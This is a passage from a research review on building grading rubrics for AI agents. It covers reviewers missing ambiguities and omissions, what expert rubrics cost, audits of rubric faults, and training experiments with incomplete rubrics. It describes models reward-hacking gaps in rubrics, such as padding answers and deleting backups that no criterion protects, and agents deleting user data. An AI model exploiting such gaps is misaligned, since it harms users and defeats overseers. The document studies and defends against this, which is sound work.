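The teams reported a smaller share of the ambiguities than of the other defects. They often settled on one meaning without realizing it. That meaning was sometimes correct, but they misinterpreted ambiguities more often than other defects. The researchers warn that such unconscious guesses are more likely to be wrong in a more complex system. Writing a precise model did not protect the teams from making them, because a person can translate an ambiguous sentence into a precise one without noticing that it has another meaning.

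This is why asking reviewers to mark unclear passages helps little. The storage company's criterion about asking looks clear both to a reviewer who counts emptying the recycle bin as a "risky action" and to one who doesn't. Checklists of ambiguous words such as "all" or "it" don't solve the problem either. In one requirements document that Kamsties, Berry and Paech mention, only 4 of the reported ambiguities were purely linguistic, while 54 depended on knowledge of the project or its field.

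They consider it most effective to ask several people with different roles what a requirement means and compare the answers. This is too much work for a long specification, but a rubric with five or twenty criteria is short enough. Reviewers could separately grade the same runs, including invented borderline cases. The disagreement would show up in a run where the agent empties the recycle bin, but not in one where it deletes one old file. The reviewers also need different backgrounds, because a group of software engineers might all have agreed on the minimum water level.

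Ribeiro (2016) cites studies suggesting that repeated inspections and discussions during a project resolve ambiguity anyway, though the thesis later questions this. Even if it is true of software projects, it would help little with a rubric that goes straight to an automated judge with no chance for clarification.

### Omissions with and without traces

A reader could detect most of the missing requirements in these experiments from the document itself. Kantorowitz and colleagues give as examples an object that the system uses but the document never defines, and an inventory system with no operation for updating the inventory. The Tamagotchi study included only gaps that a reader could find without knowing the field.

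Planted gaps may also be easier to find because a researcher who deletes a requirement can leave a reference to it elsewhere, which gives the reader a clue. Kamsties and colleagues point out that it is hard to insert a defect consistently, because a document in ordinary language repeats and supports its requirements in several places. They also think that invented defects represent only a small part of what occurs in practice. So they let most defects arise while they wrote the document, and identified them through an intensive review and the students' questions. The resulting list still includes only the defects that somebody found.

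The storage company's rubric contains no such clue about backups. Its five criteria do not contradict each other, and none mentions anything the rubric leaves undefined. To notice the omission, a reader has to know that an old, unopened folder may hold the only copy of something important. The detection rates in these experiments therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would notice omissions that depend on such knowledge, at least when the reviewers know as little about the field as most of these students did.

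Other differences favor the rubric. It may fit on one page, while the specifications in the Porter and Votta experiment ran to 24 and 31 pages. The company can also recruit a database administrator instead of a student, though these experiments don't show how much such an expert would add, because none of them compared specialists in a document's subject with newcomers to it. The company has no answer key, so when its reviewers stop finding gaps, it can't tell whether they have found nearly all of them or only the easy ones.

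## Records and audits of hand-written rubrics

Several teams that build benchmarks for AI models have recorded how many hours their experts spent on rubrics, and other researchers have examined finished rubrics for faults. Nearly all of these rubrics grade how well a model did a job, so the hours and fault rates apply only partly to rubrics meant to catch unsafe conduct. Nobody appears to have published the hours spent on a rubric of that kind.

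### What it costs to write a rubric

For *ProfBench*, Wang, Jung and colleagues (2025) recruited 38 professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write 80 tasks of the kind they might give a junior colleague. Each person devised a task, wrote the grading criteria, justified each one, and graded three models' answers. Nobody was allowed to use a language model at any stage.

*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) covers agents that search the web and write reports. One expert drafted each request and its rubric, a second sent them back for revision until satisfied, and a third made final changes. "Expert" here means someone with a strong technical background who is good at designing tasks, not a specialist in the topic.

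*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch. The rubric writers worked with one of each paper's authors to break every result into requirements small enough for an expert to check in less than 15 minutes each. They found it hard to train other people to write rubrics this good.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, reports that physicians spent 8 to 16 hours writing each case and other physicians spent 2 to 4 hours checking it.

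| Source | Criteria per task | Hours per task | Work included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | about 31 | 10–20 | Task, rubric and grading of three answers |
| Sharma and colleagues | about 26 | about 28 | All human work on the benchmark |
| *ClinConsensus* | 30 | 10–20 | Case, reference answer, rubric and review |
| Starace and colleagues | about 416 | several full days | Rubric only |

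This comes to 20 to 40 minutes per criterion for Wang and colleagues and about 65 minutes for Sharma and colleagues, although an unknown part of that time went into other work. The PaperBench criteria took only a few minutes each, probably because many repeat a similar check for different models or settings.

Expert rubrics can also be much cheaper. In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026), clinicians spent an average of 17.7 minutes on each accepted rubric, or about $29.50 at $100 an hour. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts were paid a total of about $177 per question for a rubric and a reference answer.

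Chen and colleagues call the cost of expert rubrics prohibitive. One of their examples is HealthBench, a medical benchmark by Arora and colleagues (2025), for which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria covering 5,000 conversations. That may well be true for a developer who needs separate rubrics for many thousands of training questions, but a company with one storage agent can afford $177, or even a week of an expert's time.

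### Review, revision and upkeep

Once someone has written a rubric, others have to review it, revise it after failures, update it as agents and tools change, and deal with false alarms. Builders report some information about review but almost nothing about the other tasks.

Reviewers for Wang and colleagues marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage, even though the writers were paid professionals who had passed a test of their expertise. The figure covers only the criteria they wrote, so it doesn't measure how often they left criteria out.

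Sharma and colleagues use a request about the effects of social media to show how review changes a rubric. The first draft requires the answer to discuss "different stuff like politics", while the final version requires at least five areas of society and lists examples. Review made the three criteria here more precise but added no new ones. This is only one example, but reviewers who are given a list may well spend most of their time on the criteria already in it. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing office work, therefore made completeness a separate point in its review, in which 71 experts examined 1,051 candidate tasks and 32,274 criteria.

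Some builders also test their rubrics before release. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint files, people made attempts of known quality and compared the rubrics' scores with the expected ones. The rubrics took about 150 hours of human work even though models had written the first drafts. Because benchmarks have no real users, none of these projects reports the cost of revising a rubric after an agent in real use did something harmful.

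None gives the cost of upkeep either. In OfficeTown, the builders adapted tasks and rubrics and selected criteria after the expert review, without a new round of human review. A rubric can also become less complete without being edited, as would happen if the storage company's cloud provider changed its delete command so that it also removed backups.

The cost of false alarms is also missing, and it could be large. To set a threshold for its scores, ClinConsensus had physicians answer 285 of its cases and other physicians grade the answers. The average answer satisfied only 10 of the 30 criteria, and three quarters satisfied 14 or fewer. Low scores do little harm in a benchmark, which can still compare models. But a company that flagged every failed criterion would have flagged at least three quarters of these physicians' answers, and someone would have had to review each one.

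### An estimate for 500 kinds of task

Suppose a company uses agents for 500 kinds of task, such as clearing storage or issuing refunds, wants about 30 criteria for each, and pays $100 for every hour of work. The hours for writing and review below are the midpoints from ClinConsensus. The other three rows are guesses because there is nothing to base them on.

| Work | Assumption | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
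| Writing | 12 hours per kind of task | 6,000 once | $600,000 |
| Review | 3 hours per kind of task | 1,500 once | $150,000 |
| Revision after failures | 50 incidents a year, 8 hours each | 400 a year | $40,000 |
| Upkeep | 2 changes a year per kind of task, 2 hours each | 2,000 a year | $200,000 |
| False alarms | 1% of a million safe runs a year, 10 minutes each | 1,667 a year | $167,000 |

The rubrics cost $750,000 initially and then about $407,000 a year, so the running costs add up to more than the initial cost in less than two years. If the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe runs instead of 1%, false alarms alone would cost about $833,000 a year, so unreported costs could easily make up most of the total.

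The initial cost is also very uncertain. All 500 rubrics would cost less than $15,000 at 17.7 minutes each, but $2 million at 40 hours each, which is closer to the PaperBench effort. The higher figure seems more realistic when the writer has to investigate what each tool does, and the lower one when many tasks are alike.

Sharing criteria between tasks would save money. The legal experts for LexRubric first agreed on common standards and then wrote criteria for each question, and the physicians for ClinConsensus worked from a list of 73 general criteria. The storage company's rule against sending data outside its account would suit nearly all of its agents. However, any gap in the shared criteria would affect all 500 rubrics.

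### Nine kinds of rubric failure

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents a taxonomy of rubric failures called RIFT. Three experts wrote free-form critiques of rubrics, a model grouped the critiques into candidate types of failure, and the experts revised the result. They then applied the categories to more rubrics until no new types appeared. In all, they used 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models, which mostly cover instruction following and research.

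The examples in this table apply their nine categories to the storage agent.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A judgment word has no objective standard | "The agent asks before risky actions" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact but has no source or procedure | "The list is accurate", with no deletion log to compare it with |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item combines several requirements without partial credit | "The agent frees space, asks first and reports well" |
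| Missing criterion | The task asks for something that no criterion checks | The company asks for a list of deletions, but the rubric doesn't mention one |
| Rigid criterion | The rubric is stricter than the task | "The list is a spreadsheet with five columns" |
| Redundant criteria | Two items reward the same behavior | "Frees 2 terabytes" and "reduces storage use by 2 terabytes" |
| Hackability | Superficial features are enough for a top score | "The report mentions safety three times" |
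| Misalignment | The rubric grades the wrong aim | "The agent makes the website faster" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor items outweigh essential ones | 10 points for the list and 1 for protecting data |

The lost backup doesn't count as a missing criterion under this definition. Under the decision rules, an auditor lists what the task description requires and checks that each requirement has a criterion. One example is a request for a 200-word email with a subject line, paired with a rubric that covers only tone and grammar. An auditor can find those gaps by comparing two short texts. But a request to clear out old files doesn't mention backups, so an auditor who followed the rules exactly could pass the storage company's rubric.

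### Planted faults in expert rubrics

Aich and colleagues then tested whether measurements of a rubric can reveal which failure it has. They took 60 rubrics written by human experts, half for professional work products and half for command-line tasks. They planted each of the first eight failures in half of every rubric's criteria, producing 480 faulty versions. To plant missing criteria, for example, they deleted some. For 15 of the tasks, they also made versions with a quarter or three quarters of the criteria affected, bringing the total to 720.

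They computed 17 measurements, or "signals", for each version. One comes from a method that psychologists use to check tests, in which a panel votes on whether each item is essential. If n of N panelists vote yes, the criterion's content validity ratio is:

(n − N/2) / (N/2)

With five panelists, four yes votes give a ratio of (4 − 2.5)/2.5 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if everyone votes yes and −1 if nobody does. Other signals measure how closely the criteria relate to the task's aims, whether they cover those aims in proportion, and how much they repeat each other.

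A simple statistical classifier used the signals to identify the planted failure in 75.0% of the 480 versions, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, given the task and the rubric and asked to name the failure, was right only 56.7% of the time. It recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as healthy and never identified ungrounded verification.

The comparison favors the classifier, however, because it used the change in each signal between the original rubric and the damaged version, while the model never saw the original. The model's test also included the 60 undamaged rubrics and a ninth possible answer, "none". Like the model, a company checking its own rubric has no perfect original to compare it with. Aich and colleagues acknowledge that diagnosing rubrics outside their experiment would need norms from many rubrics.

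This matters most for missing criteria. Deleting criteria changed the number of items, but the average content validity ratio stayed about as high, as expected, because it covers only the remaining criteria, which are as essential as before. The storage company's five criteria could all get unanimous votes even if a sixth were missing. Merging criteria into vague combinations raised one of the relevance scores, so a company that used this score as a target could make its rubric worse.

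The signals could in principle also reveal a gap through the aims that the panel proposes for the task. For example, a panelist could propose an aim about backups that no criterion serves. But the panel consists of five short expert profiles that GPT-5.5 writes and then plays, which included a cardiologist and a paramedic for a task about emergency heart care. Because all five votes come from the same model, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among five people, and the panel may miss whatever that model tends to miss.

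### Weights that favor minor criteria

Aich and colleagues argue that signals based only on the criteria's text miss problems with weighting. When they shifted weight from essential criteria to minor ones without changing any wording, 16 of the 17 signals stayed the same. They therefore compared each rubric's weights directly with the panel's votes.

This comparison was possible for 48 of the 60 expert rubrics. In 10 of those 48 (21%), the correlation was negative, meaning that criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more weight. The human writers of these rubrics disagreed with a simulated panel, and they may sometimes have been right. A slightly negative correlation can also arise by chance in a short rubric.

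On average, a response could fail the lowest-weighted criterion that the panel considered essential and still keep 95% of its score, which matters even when the weights are in a sensible order. The storage company's three critical criteria prevent this, but a writer who misjudges what is essential could also leave a criterion off that list.

### Audits of rubrics and instructions for agents

In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether rubrics for agents were complete enough. Their benchmark has 300 tasks and 2,159 rubric items. A second author reviewed each task, and the team tested it on several models before release. Two senior PhD students in computer science then audited a sample of 180 tasks, looking at each task, its full rubric and the evidence available to the judge.

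| Question for the auditors | Tasks that passed |
|---|---|
| Does the rubric match the ability the task is meant to test? | 94.4% |
| Does it adequately cover the key conditions for success? | 96.1% |
| Does it rely on evidence that the judge actually has? | 97.2% |

Only seven of the 180 rubrics failed on coverage. Allowing for sampling error, the failure rate for similar tasks is probably between about 2% and 8%. This is good evidence that careful authors can cover what a task asks for, but weak evidence about safety, because the auditors judged conditions for success, not ways the agent could do damage.

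The benchmark has separate safety rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone not authorized in the task. Breaking one sets the score for the whole task to zero. The 125 rules cover only 86 of the 300 tasks, so in the other 214 no action can trigger the penalty. Some of those tasks, such as answering questions about a video, offer few chances to do harm. But a rubric can still pass the audit for coverage without listing any unsafe action.

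Some of the tasks also contain deliberately planted dangers. In one, an email tells the agent to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list has three people with that name, and emailing any of them without asking breaks a safety rule. Nine of the 14 models scored zero on this task in all three attempts. The rule works well, but its author, unlike the storage company, knew about the danger from having put it there.

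In many software projects, people write standing instructions for coding agents in a file called AGENTS.md. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) treated 34 of these files as requirements documents and checked each for five elements: a definition of success, criteria for judging the work, limits on what the agent may do, different handling for different kinds of data, and a check before the agent finishes. Three models scored every file from 0 to 5.

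Of the 102 scores, 38 (37%) were below 2.5. That percentage depends heavily on the scorer, since Claude scored half of the files below 2.5 and Gemini only 15%. Zietsman's own file had the highest average, although the scoring was blind to authorship. All three models still rated the handling of different kinds of data as the weakest element.

The details of the files are more useful than the percentage. Many describe what the agent should do without defining what it must not do. One refers the agent to a rules document that doesn't exist. The files were written to instruct agents, not to judge them, but a company that bases its rubric on one will probably copy its gaps. The scores also measure only whether an element is present, so a file could get full marks for its limits on the agent even if those limits don't cover the one command that deletes everything.

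### Wording and the judge's verdict

Auditing a rubric's text also can't establish that a judge will apply the rubric properly. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge other models' answers to HealthBench questions. They then trained a classifier to predict the verdicts from the wording of the criteria, without the question or the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 80% and 88%, compared with 50% for a classifier that always gives the same verdict.

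Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable, because some criteria are so hard that nearly every answer fails them. To test whether the judge was taking the answers into account, Bagaria and colleagues had another model write two answers for each of about 500 criteria, one that satisfied the criterion and one that violated it. The judge got both right in only 37.7% of the pairs. It reversed the verdicts in 17.8% and gave both answers the same verdict in the rest.

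The researchers also reversed the meaning of criteria while keeping the answers unchanged. The verdict changed as it should have in 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. A model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them by hand, but some may not have been exact opposites.

These are mostly judge errors, and the judge had only 7 billion parameters, so a current frontier model would probably do much better. A company can cheaply run the same test on its own judge, for example by editing the record of a safe run so that the agent deletes a recent file, then checking that the verdict changes. Words such as "not" and "fail" were more common in criteria the judge marked unsatisfied, so prohibitions deserve particular attention.

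Human experts can apply clear criteria very consistently. When Wang and colleagues had two more experts regrade 1,127 verdicts, agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. This score doesn't measure whether the rubric is missing any criteria.

### Dangers that the task description does not suggest

PaperBench shows how a very detailed rubric can leave out a whole type of misconduct. Its hundreds of criteria per paper cover whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran and whether the results match the paper. The agents could search the web, but the rules banned them from using the original authors' code. The researchers had foreseen this kind of cheating, but the criteria would not have caught it, since an agent that copied the code could satisfy many of them. They therefore searched the logs separately for forbidden web addresses and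 disqualified 10 of 646 runs.

Starace and colleagues divide each aim in their rubric into parts and treat the aim as met when all its parts are met. This works if the list of parts is complete, and for a replication, the original paper and its author can help show whether it is. No such document exists for "the agent does no serious harm", and a missing part would only make that aim look easier to meet.

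Auditors can look for such gaps by comparing a rubric with an outside source. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that medical AI neglects real treatment outcomes, compared the criteria of HealthBench Professional with medical guidelines. Of the 985 clinical criteria, 881 (89%) had support in the relevant guideline, 67 concerned something it didn't mention, and 28 contradicted it. A model did most of the checking, and people verified some of it.

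That audit started from the criteria, so it could find wrong ones but not missing ones. To find missing ones, an auditor could take each recommendation in the guideline and look for a criterion that covers it. The storage company could similarly list every destructive command in its cloud provider's manual and check which criterion would catch its misuse. That might uncover a danger like the one in the PocketOS case. But the company couldn't learn from the manual which of its old folders holds the only copy of its customer database.

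## Training experiments with incomplete rubrics

Training can turn an omission in a rubric into an easy way to earn reward, as with the storage company's backup. How strongly training then reinforces the harmful behavior depends on how the agent's attempts at a task compare with each other.

Suppose the agent attempts the storage task eight times. In two attempts it deletes the backup folder, frees two terabytes and scores 1. In the other six it leaves the folder alone, frees too little space and scores 0.85. The training method that most of the studies below use then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

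advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The average score here is 0.8875 and the standard deviation is about 0.065, so the two destructive attempts get advantages of +1.73 and the six harmless ones get −0.58. Training therefore reinforces the destructive attempts and discourages the harmless ones. If the agent could free two terabytes just as easily without touching the backup, all eight attempts would score the same and training would favor none of them. An omission is most dangerous when the omitted harm helps the agent earn points on other parts of the rubric.

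### Verdicts with and without the rubric

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues published experiments that separate this problem from judge error. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a dataset of largely model-generated criteria. In each field, they used GPT-4o-mini as the judge in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and more expensive, in another.

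To measure judge error, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria for which the model had just started to receive credit and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Typical errors were accepting half of a two-part criterion or giving credit for a claim that the answer only implied.

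To find faults in the rubrics themselves, the researchers compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge with those from the same model before training. When the panel of three models used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The panel reached a clear majority both with and without the rubric on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of those (70%), it chose the trained model when it used the rubric and the untrained model when it didn't.

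A weak judge can't explain this reversal, because the same models gave both sets of verdicts. Either the criteria left out something that mattered or their weights were wrong. When judging without the rubric, the models also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column shows the change on questions from HealthBench, which the researchers did not use for training.

| Quality | Before training | Change | Change on HealthBench |
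|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Training improved completeness but made most other qualities worse. Safety, which is what an oversight rubric is for, hardly changed. The trained model satisfied 60% of the criteria that ask for safety disclaimers, up from 26%, but the judges did not consider its answers any safer.

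The judges "without the rubric" still had instructions. Their prompt listed the five qualities in the table and instructed them to pay special attention to false claims and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. The experiment therefore compares a long, specific rubric with a short, general one that warns against the fault the training produced. The researchers also checked the panel against human experts, but only on whether an answer satisfies a given criterion. They did not check whether people share the panel's overall preference for the untrained model, and the three judges may share some errors.

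*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeated the comparison with another model, Qwen3-4B, in four fields. Two judges from different model families compared pairs of answers without seeing a rubric. The figures below show how often they preferred the untrained model's answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Field | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 66% | 94% |
| Science | 1% | 90% |
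| Dialogue | 24% | 45% |
| Writing | 0% | 1% |

The reversal in medicine is fairly well supported, though the two judges disagree about its size. In science they reach opposite conclusions. In writing both strongly prefer the trained model, so training on an incomplete rubric does not always make a model worse overall.

These percentages are fractions of questions on which judges preferred one written answer to another, not uncovered shares. The models had no tools with which to do damage. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so chance could explain part of each difference, but the judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model in all four main runs.

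### Criteria that reward and criteria that penalize

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics gave too much credit for including things and too little for avoiding faults. They had a model sort 12,956 criteria into two kinds, based on what the judge has to check. One kind rewards an answer for containing something, such as three symptoms or advice to see a doctor. The other penalizes faults, such as a false statement or an invented rule.

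| | Reward including something | Penalize faults |
|---|---|---|
| Share of weight, training rubrics | 90.2% | 8.6% |
| Share of weight, HealthBench | 76.1% | 22.5% |
| Satisfied before training | 27.6% | 51.6% |
| Satisfied after training | 42.5% | 49.6% |

The last two rows refer to the training rubrics. A few criteria fit neither kind.

The imbalance is understandable, because a doctor can list the facts that a good answer about a fever should contain, but can't list every way in which such an answer might mislead. The model responded with longer answers, which grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more claims, including more false ones. Among answers to the same question, those that satisfied more of the rewarding criteria tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher share of false claims (−0.01). The number of false claims seems to have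 risen because the answers made more claims, not because each claim was more likely to be false.

The reversal was weaker on HealthBench, which penalizes faults more heavily, at 237 of 718 prompts (33%) instead of 70%. This fits the explanation, although the questions also differ. All of this evidence is correlational. The researchers did not test whether training a model on rubrics with more penalties would make the decline disappear, but they name this as a next step.

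A company can quickly check the balance between the two kinds of criteria, but it learns little about coverage from doing so. The storage company's rubric gives 10 of its 20 points to things the agent must not do, far more than either set of medical rubrics, but still omits the backup.

### Changing how the existing criteria count

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues instead that the main fault is compensation, where easy points make up for a critical failure. To test this, the researchers kept the wording of the criteria and changed only the scoring, so that a model earned the points for a group of related criteria only if it satisfied all of them.

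They measured the result in two ways. "Appropriateness" is the score on physician-written criteria kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. "Coverage" is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score developers usually report.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
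| Standard sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Standard sum, answers 42% shorter | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups, same wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without any new criteria, so how scores add up matters. Length alone doesn't explain the loss, since shorter answers did hardly any better.

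But more than half of the loss remains in every version, which the researchers attribute mainly to the groups themselves still being added together. One of their results is evidence against this explanation. When they put all criteria into a single group, so that nothing was left to add, appropriateness was still only 36.9. Training in that version had a separate problem, because about two thirds of the time all attempts at a question got the same score and the model had nothing to learn from. Still, missing criteria could well account for part of the remaining loss.

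In the same paper, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Adding a recommendation for a needless, high-risk medical test raised the standard reward by 0.3 points, a smaller change than the 1 point caused by paraphrasing. No criterion forbade needless tests, so the standard reward did not penalize the recommendation. The reward fell by 1.4 points under grouping with the original wording and by 5.8 points under the version with failure clauses.

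Grouping therefore makes existing criteria harder to exploit, while a failure clause can add a missing criterion if the model writing the clause identifies the danger. For the storage company, grouping "frees 2 terabytes" with "deletes no recent file" would not protect the backup, because the destructive run satisfies both criteria.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, made the reward less predictable without changing the criteria or how their scores were summed. At every training step they ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for a question, and used the same remaining criteria for all attempts at it so that the scores stayed comparable. This is meant to keep a trick, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, from being rewarded every time. They tracked quality with a stronger judge on questions and rubrics that the model had not trained on.

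For the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, dropping half of the criteria raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Dropout left the peak score about the same in medicine and raised it somewhat in science. After its peak, the science score fell by 21.5 points without dropout and by 16.4 points with it, so dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. It also adds no criteria to the rubric. Dropping 60% of the criteria made the medical result slightly worse than dropping none. Dropping similarly worded criteria together worked a little better than dropping them individually, because a near-copy left in the rubric keeps rewarding the same trick.

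The smaller gains may be due to chance, because Yang and colleagues trained almost every version only once. In medicine, they trained the 4-billion-parameter model twice with half the criteria dropped at random, and it scored 26.2% in one run and 23.1% in the other. Without dropout, it scored 23.2%. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing, but it also comes from a single pair of runs.

Randomly dropping criteria also carries a risk in safety training that these medical and science questions could not reveal. Whenever the storage company's data criterion was dropped, the agent could send data outside the account without losing points. Yang and colleagues mention exempting criteria that must always apply, but they did not test this.

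### Adding and revising criteria during training

The most direct remedy is to write the missing criteria. RIFL, a method that Yang and colleagues describe, adds a fixed set of penalties for known faults to every rubric. This fills only known gaps, and somebody has to write the penalties.

Rezaei and colleagues (2025), whom Mahmoud and colleagues cite, update the rubric during training in response to comparisons between pairs of answers, a method called online elicitation. The argument for it is that people writing a rubric in advance can't anticipate faults that appear only as the model changes. Online updates can add missing criteria, provided that whoever compares the answers notices the relevant difference. If one storage run deletes the old folder and another keeps it, a model comparing them might write a criterion about backups, or it might write one that rewards the first run for freeing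 more space. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing whether online updates prevent the decline they found, but did not do so.

For agents, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Critic Falls Behind*, developed a system that revises criteria as the agent changes. It leaves the model itself alone and improves the "harness", meaning the instructions, tools, memory and control logic around it. Each round has four main steps:

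1. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and a model looks for recurring mistakes in the failed runs.
2. The model turns these mistakes into new criteria. A judge applies the new and old criteria to the runs without knowing which ones succeeded.
3. The system ranks the criteria, mainly by how well they distinguish failed runs from successful ones, and proposes changes to the harness based on the top ten.
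4. It adopts a change only if the agent's results on separate validation tasks improve enough.

Training Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with a rubric that was updated during training raised its average score on unseen tasks in five fields, including software engineering and web research, from 44.2% to 53.7%. The score reached only 44.4% with a rubric that stayed fixed after the start, and 45.8% with no rubric. The fixed rubric was therefore no better than none, which is a strong argument for keeping criteria current.

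The system does add missing criteria, but its selection method suits performance better than safety, which none of the five fields tested. New criteria come from failed tasks, so the run that destroyed the storage company's backup would not produce one, because it counts as a success. The system also rejects new criteria that rarely apply, so a criterion about sole copies, relevant to perhaps two runs in a thousand, might never be added. It sets existing criteria aside once the failures they describe stop appearing.

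Revising a rubric can also mean clarifying it. The system in *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) rewords criteria between training stages but keeps what they require. For example, it can change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location", because the first wording gave credit to answers that only mentioned regional differences.

Such undeserved credit is common. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had each earned credit for a criterion and had a model remove everything that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Their method improved accuracy on PubMedQA, a test of medical research questions, by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with a fixed judge. Besides rewording the rubric, the method changes the weights and makes the judge check whether the required content is present, so rewording may have contributed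 only part of the gain. The method addresses ambiguity and judge error but does not fix omissions from the rubric.

### Agents trained on safety rubrics

Of the training experiments here, RUBAS is closest to the storage company's situation. In this June 2026 work, Loye and colleagues trained agents with simulated tools, using safety rubrics. The rubrics have four dimensions, whose weights depend on the kind of task. One kind is the "sensitive" task, which is legitimate but risky.

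| Dimension | What it checks | Harmful | Sensitive | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-use safety | Right tools, right order, no forbidden ones | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Argument safety | Safe values and no secrets passed to tools | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Response safety | No disallowed content in the final message | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Helpfulness | The agent completes legitimate tasks | 0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

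To create a risky task, the researchers combined one of ten risk categories, such as financial harm, with one of six patterns of failure, such as an ambiguous instruction. GPT-5.1 used the combination to write a task and a simulated environment, and then wrote a rubric for the task. Most criteria follow templates, such as a ban on calling a certain tool or on passing a value above a set limit. The 2,353 training tasks included 2,000 harmful ones and only 118 ordinary ones.

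The researchers discarded rubrics that referred to nonexistent tool parameters, but this check doesn't detect dangers that a rubric omits. Human reviewers also revised the rubrics for 200 tasks and generally made them stricter, which suggests that GPT-5.1 had been too lenient. The researchers report how much these revisions changed the scores, but not how many missing criteria the reviewers added.

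The experiments tested three models on four safety benchmarks. The table shows the average risk score, where lower is safer. The "simple rule" is an alternative reward that depends only on whether the agent refused and which tools it called.

| Model | Before training | Simple rule | RUBAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52.7% | 24.2% | 15.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.8% | 26.4% | 24.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 37.1% | Training failed | 28.2% |

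All three models became safer and kept most of their ability to use tools. On the 8-billion-parameter model, that ability fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. The advantage over the simple rule was large for the smaller Qwen model and slight for the larger one.

These results don't show how the agents handle dangers that the criteria leave out. The test prompts were new to the agents, but the researchers did not sort them by whether a training criterion had covered the same danger. The training material also overlapped with the benchmarks. Of the 805 tool names used to build the training environments, 677 came from two of the four benchmarks, and the risk categories drew partly on a third. The trained agents did worst on the fourth, Agent Security Bench. Their risk score there fell from 91% to 47% for the smaller Qwen model and from 99% to 78% for the larger one, but did not fall for GLM-4.7-Flash.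 The agents may have done worst on this benchmark because its attacks were less familiar, or because they are harder, since the untrained models also did worst on it. A direct test would leave one risk category out of training and then measure behavior in that category.

Loye and colleagues came closest to such a test when they removed one whole dimension at a time from the training of the smaller Qwen model. The safety score (100% minus the average risk) was 84.1% with all four dimensions, 72.1% without response safety, and 78.4% without tool-use safety. Without argument safety, it rose to 90.3%, but the model's ability to use tools fell by 3.8 points. A gap in a rubric can therefore make an agent look safer, perhaps because the agent does less or because the benchmarks rarely test what the missing criteria covered.

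One of their examples closely resembles the storage task. A user asks an agent to clear unnecessary files and apps from a phone. Agents trained with three other methods deleted two apps, including a banking app, while the RUBAS agent asked which apps to remove. The researchers say it recognized the risk of losing data. But according to its recorded reasoning, it asked because it believed it had no tool for checking the size of apps. Asking was still the safer choice, but the agent might not ask if it had such a tool. Asking also did not save the storage company's backup, because an employee approved the deletion when that agent asked.

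## Studies of agent runs and the unsafe behavior that criteria do not name

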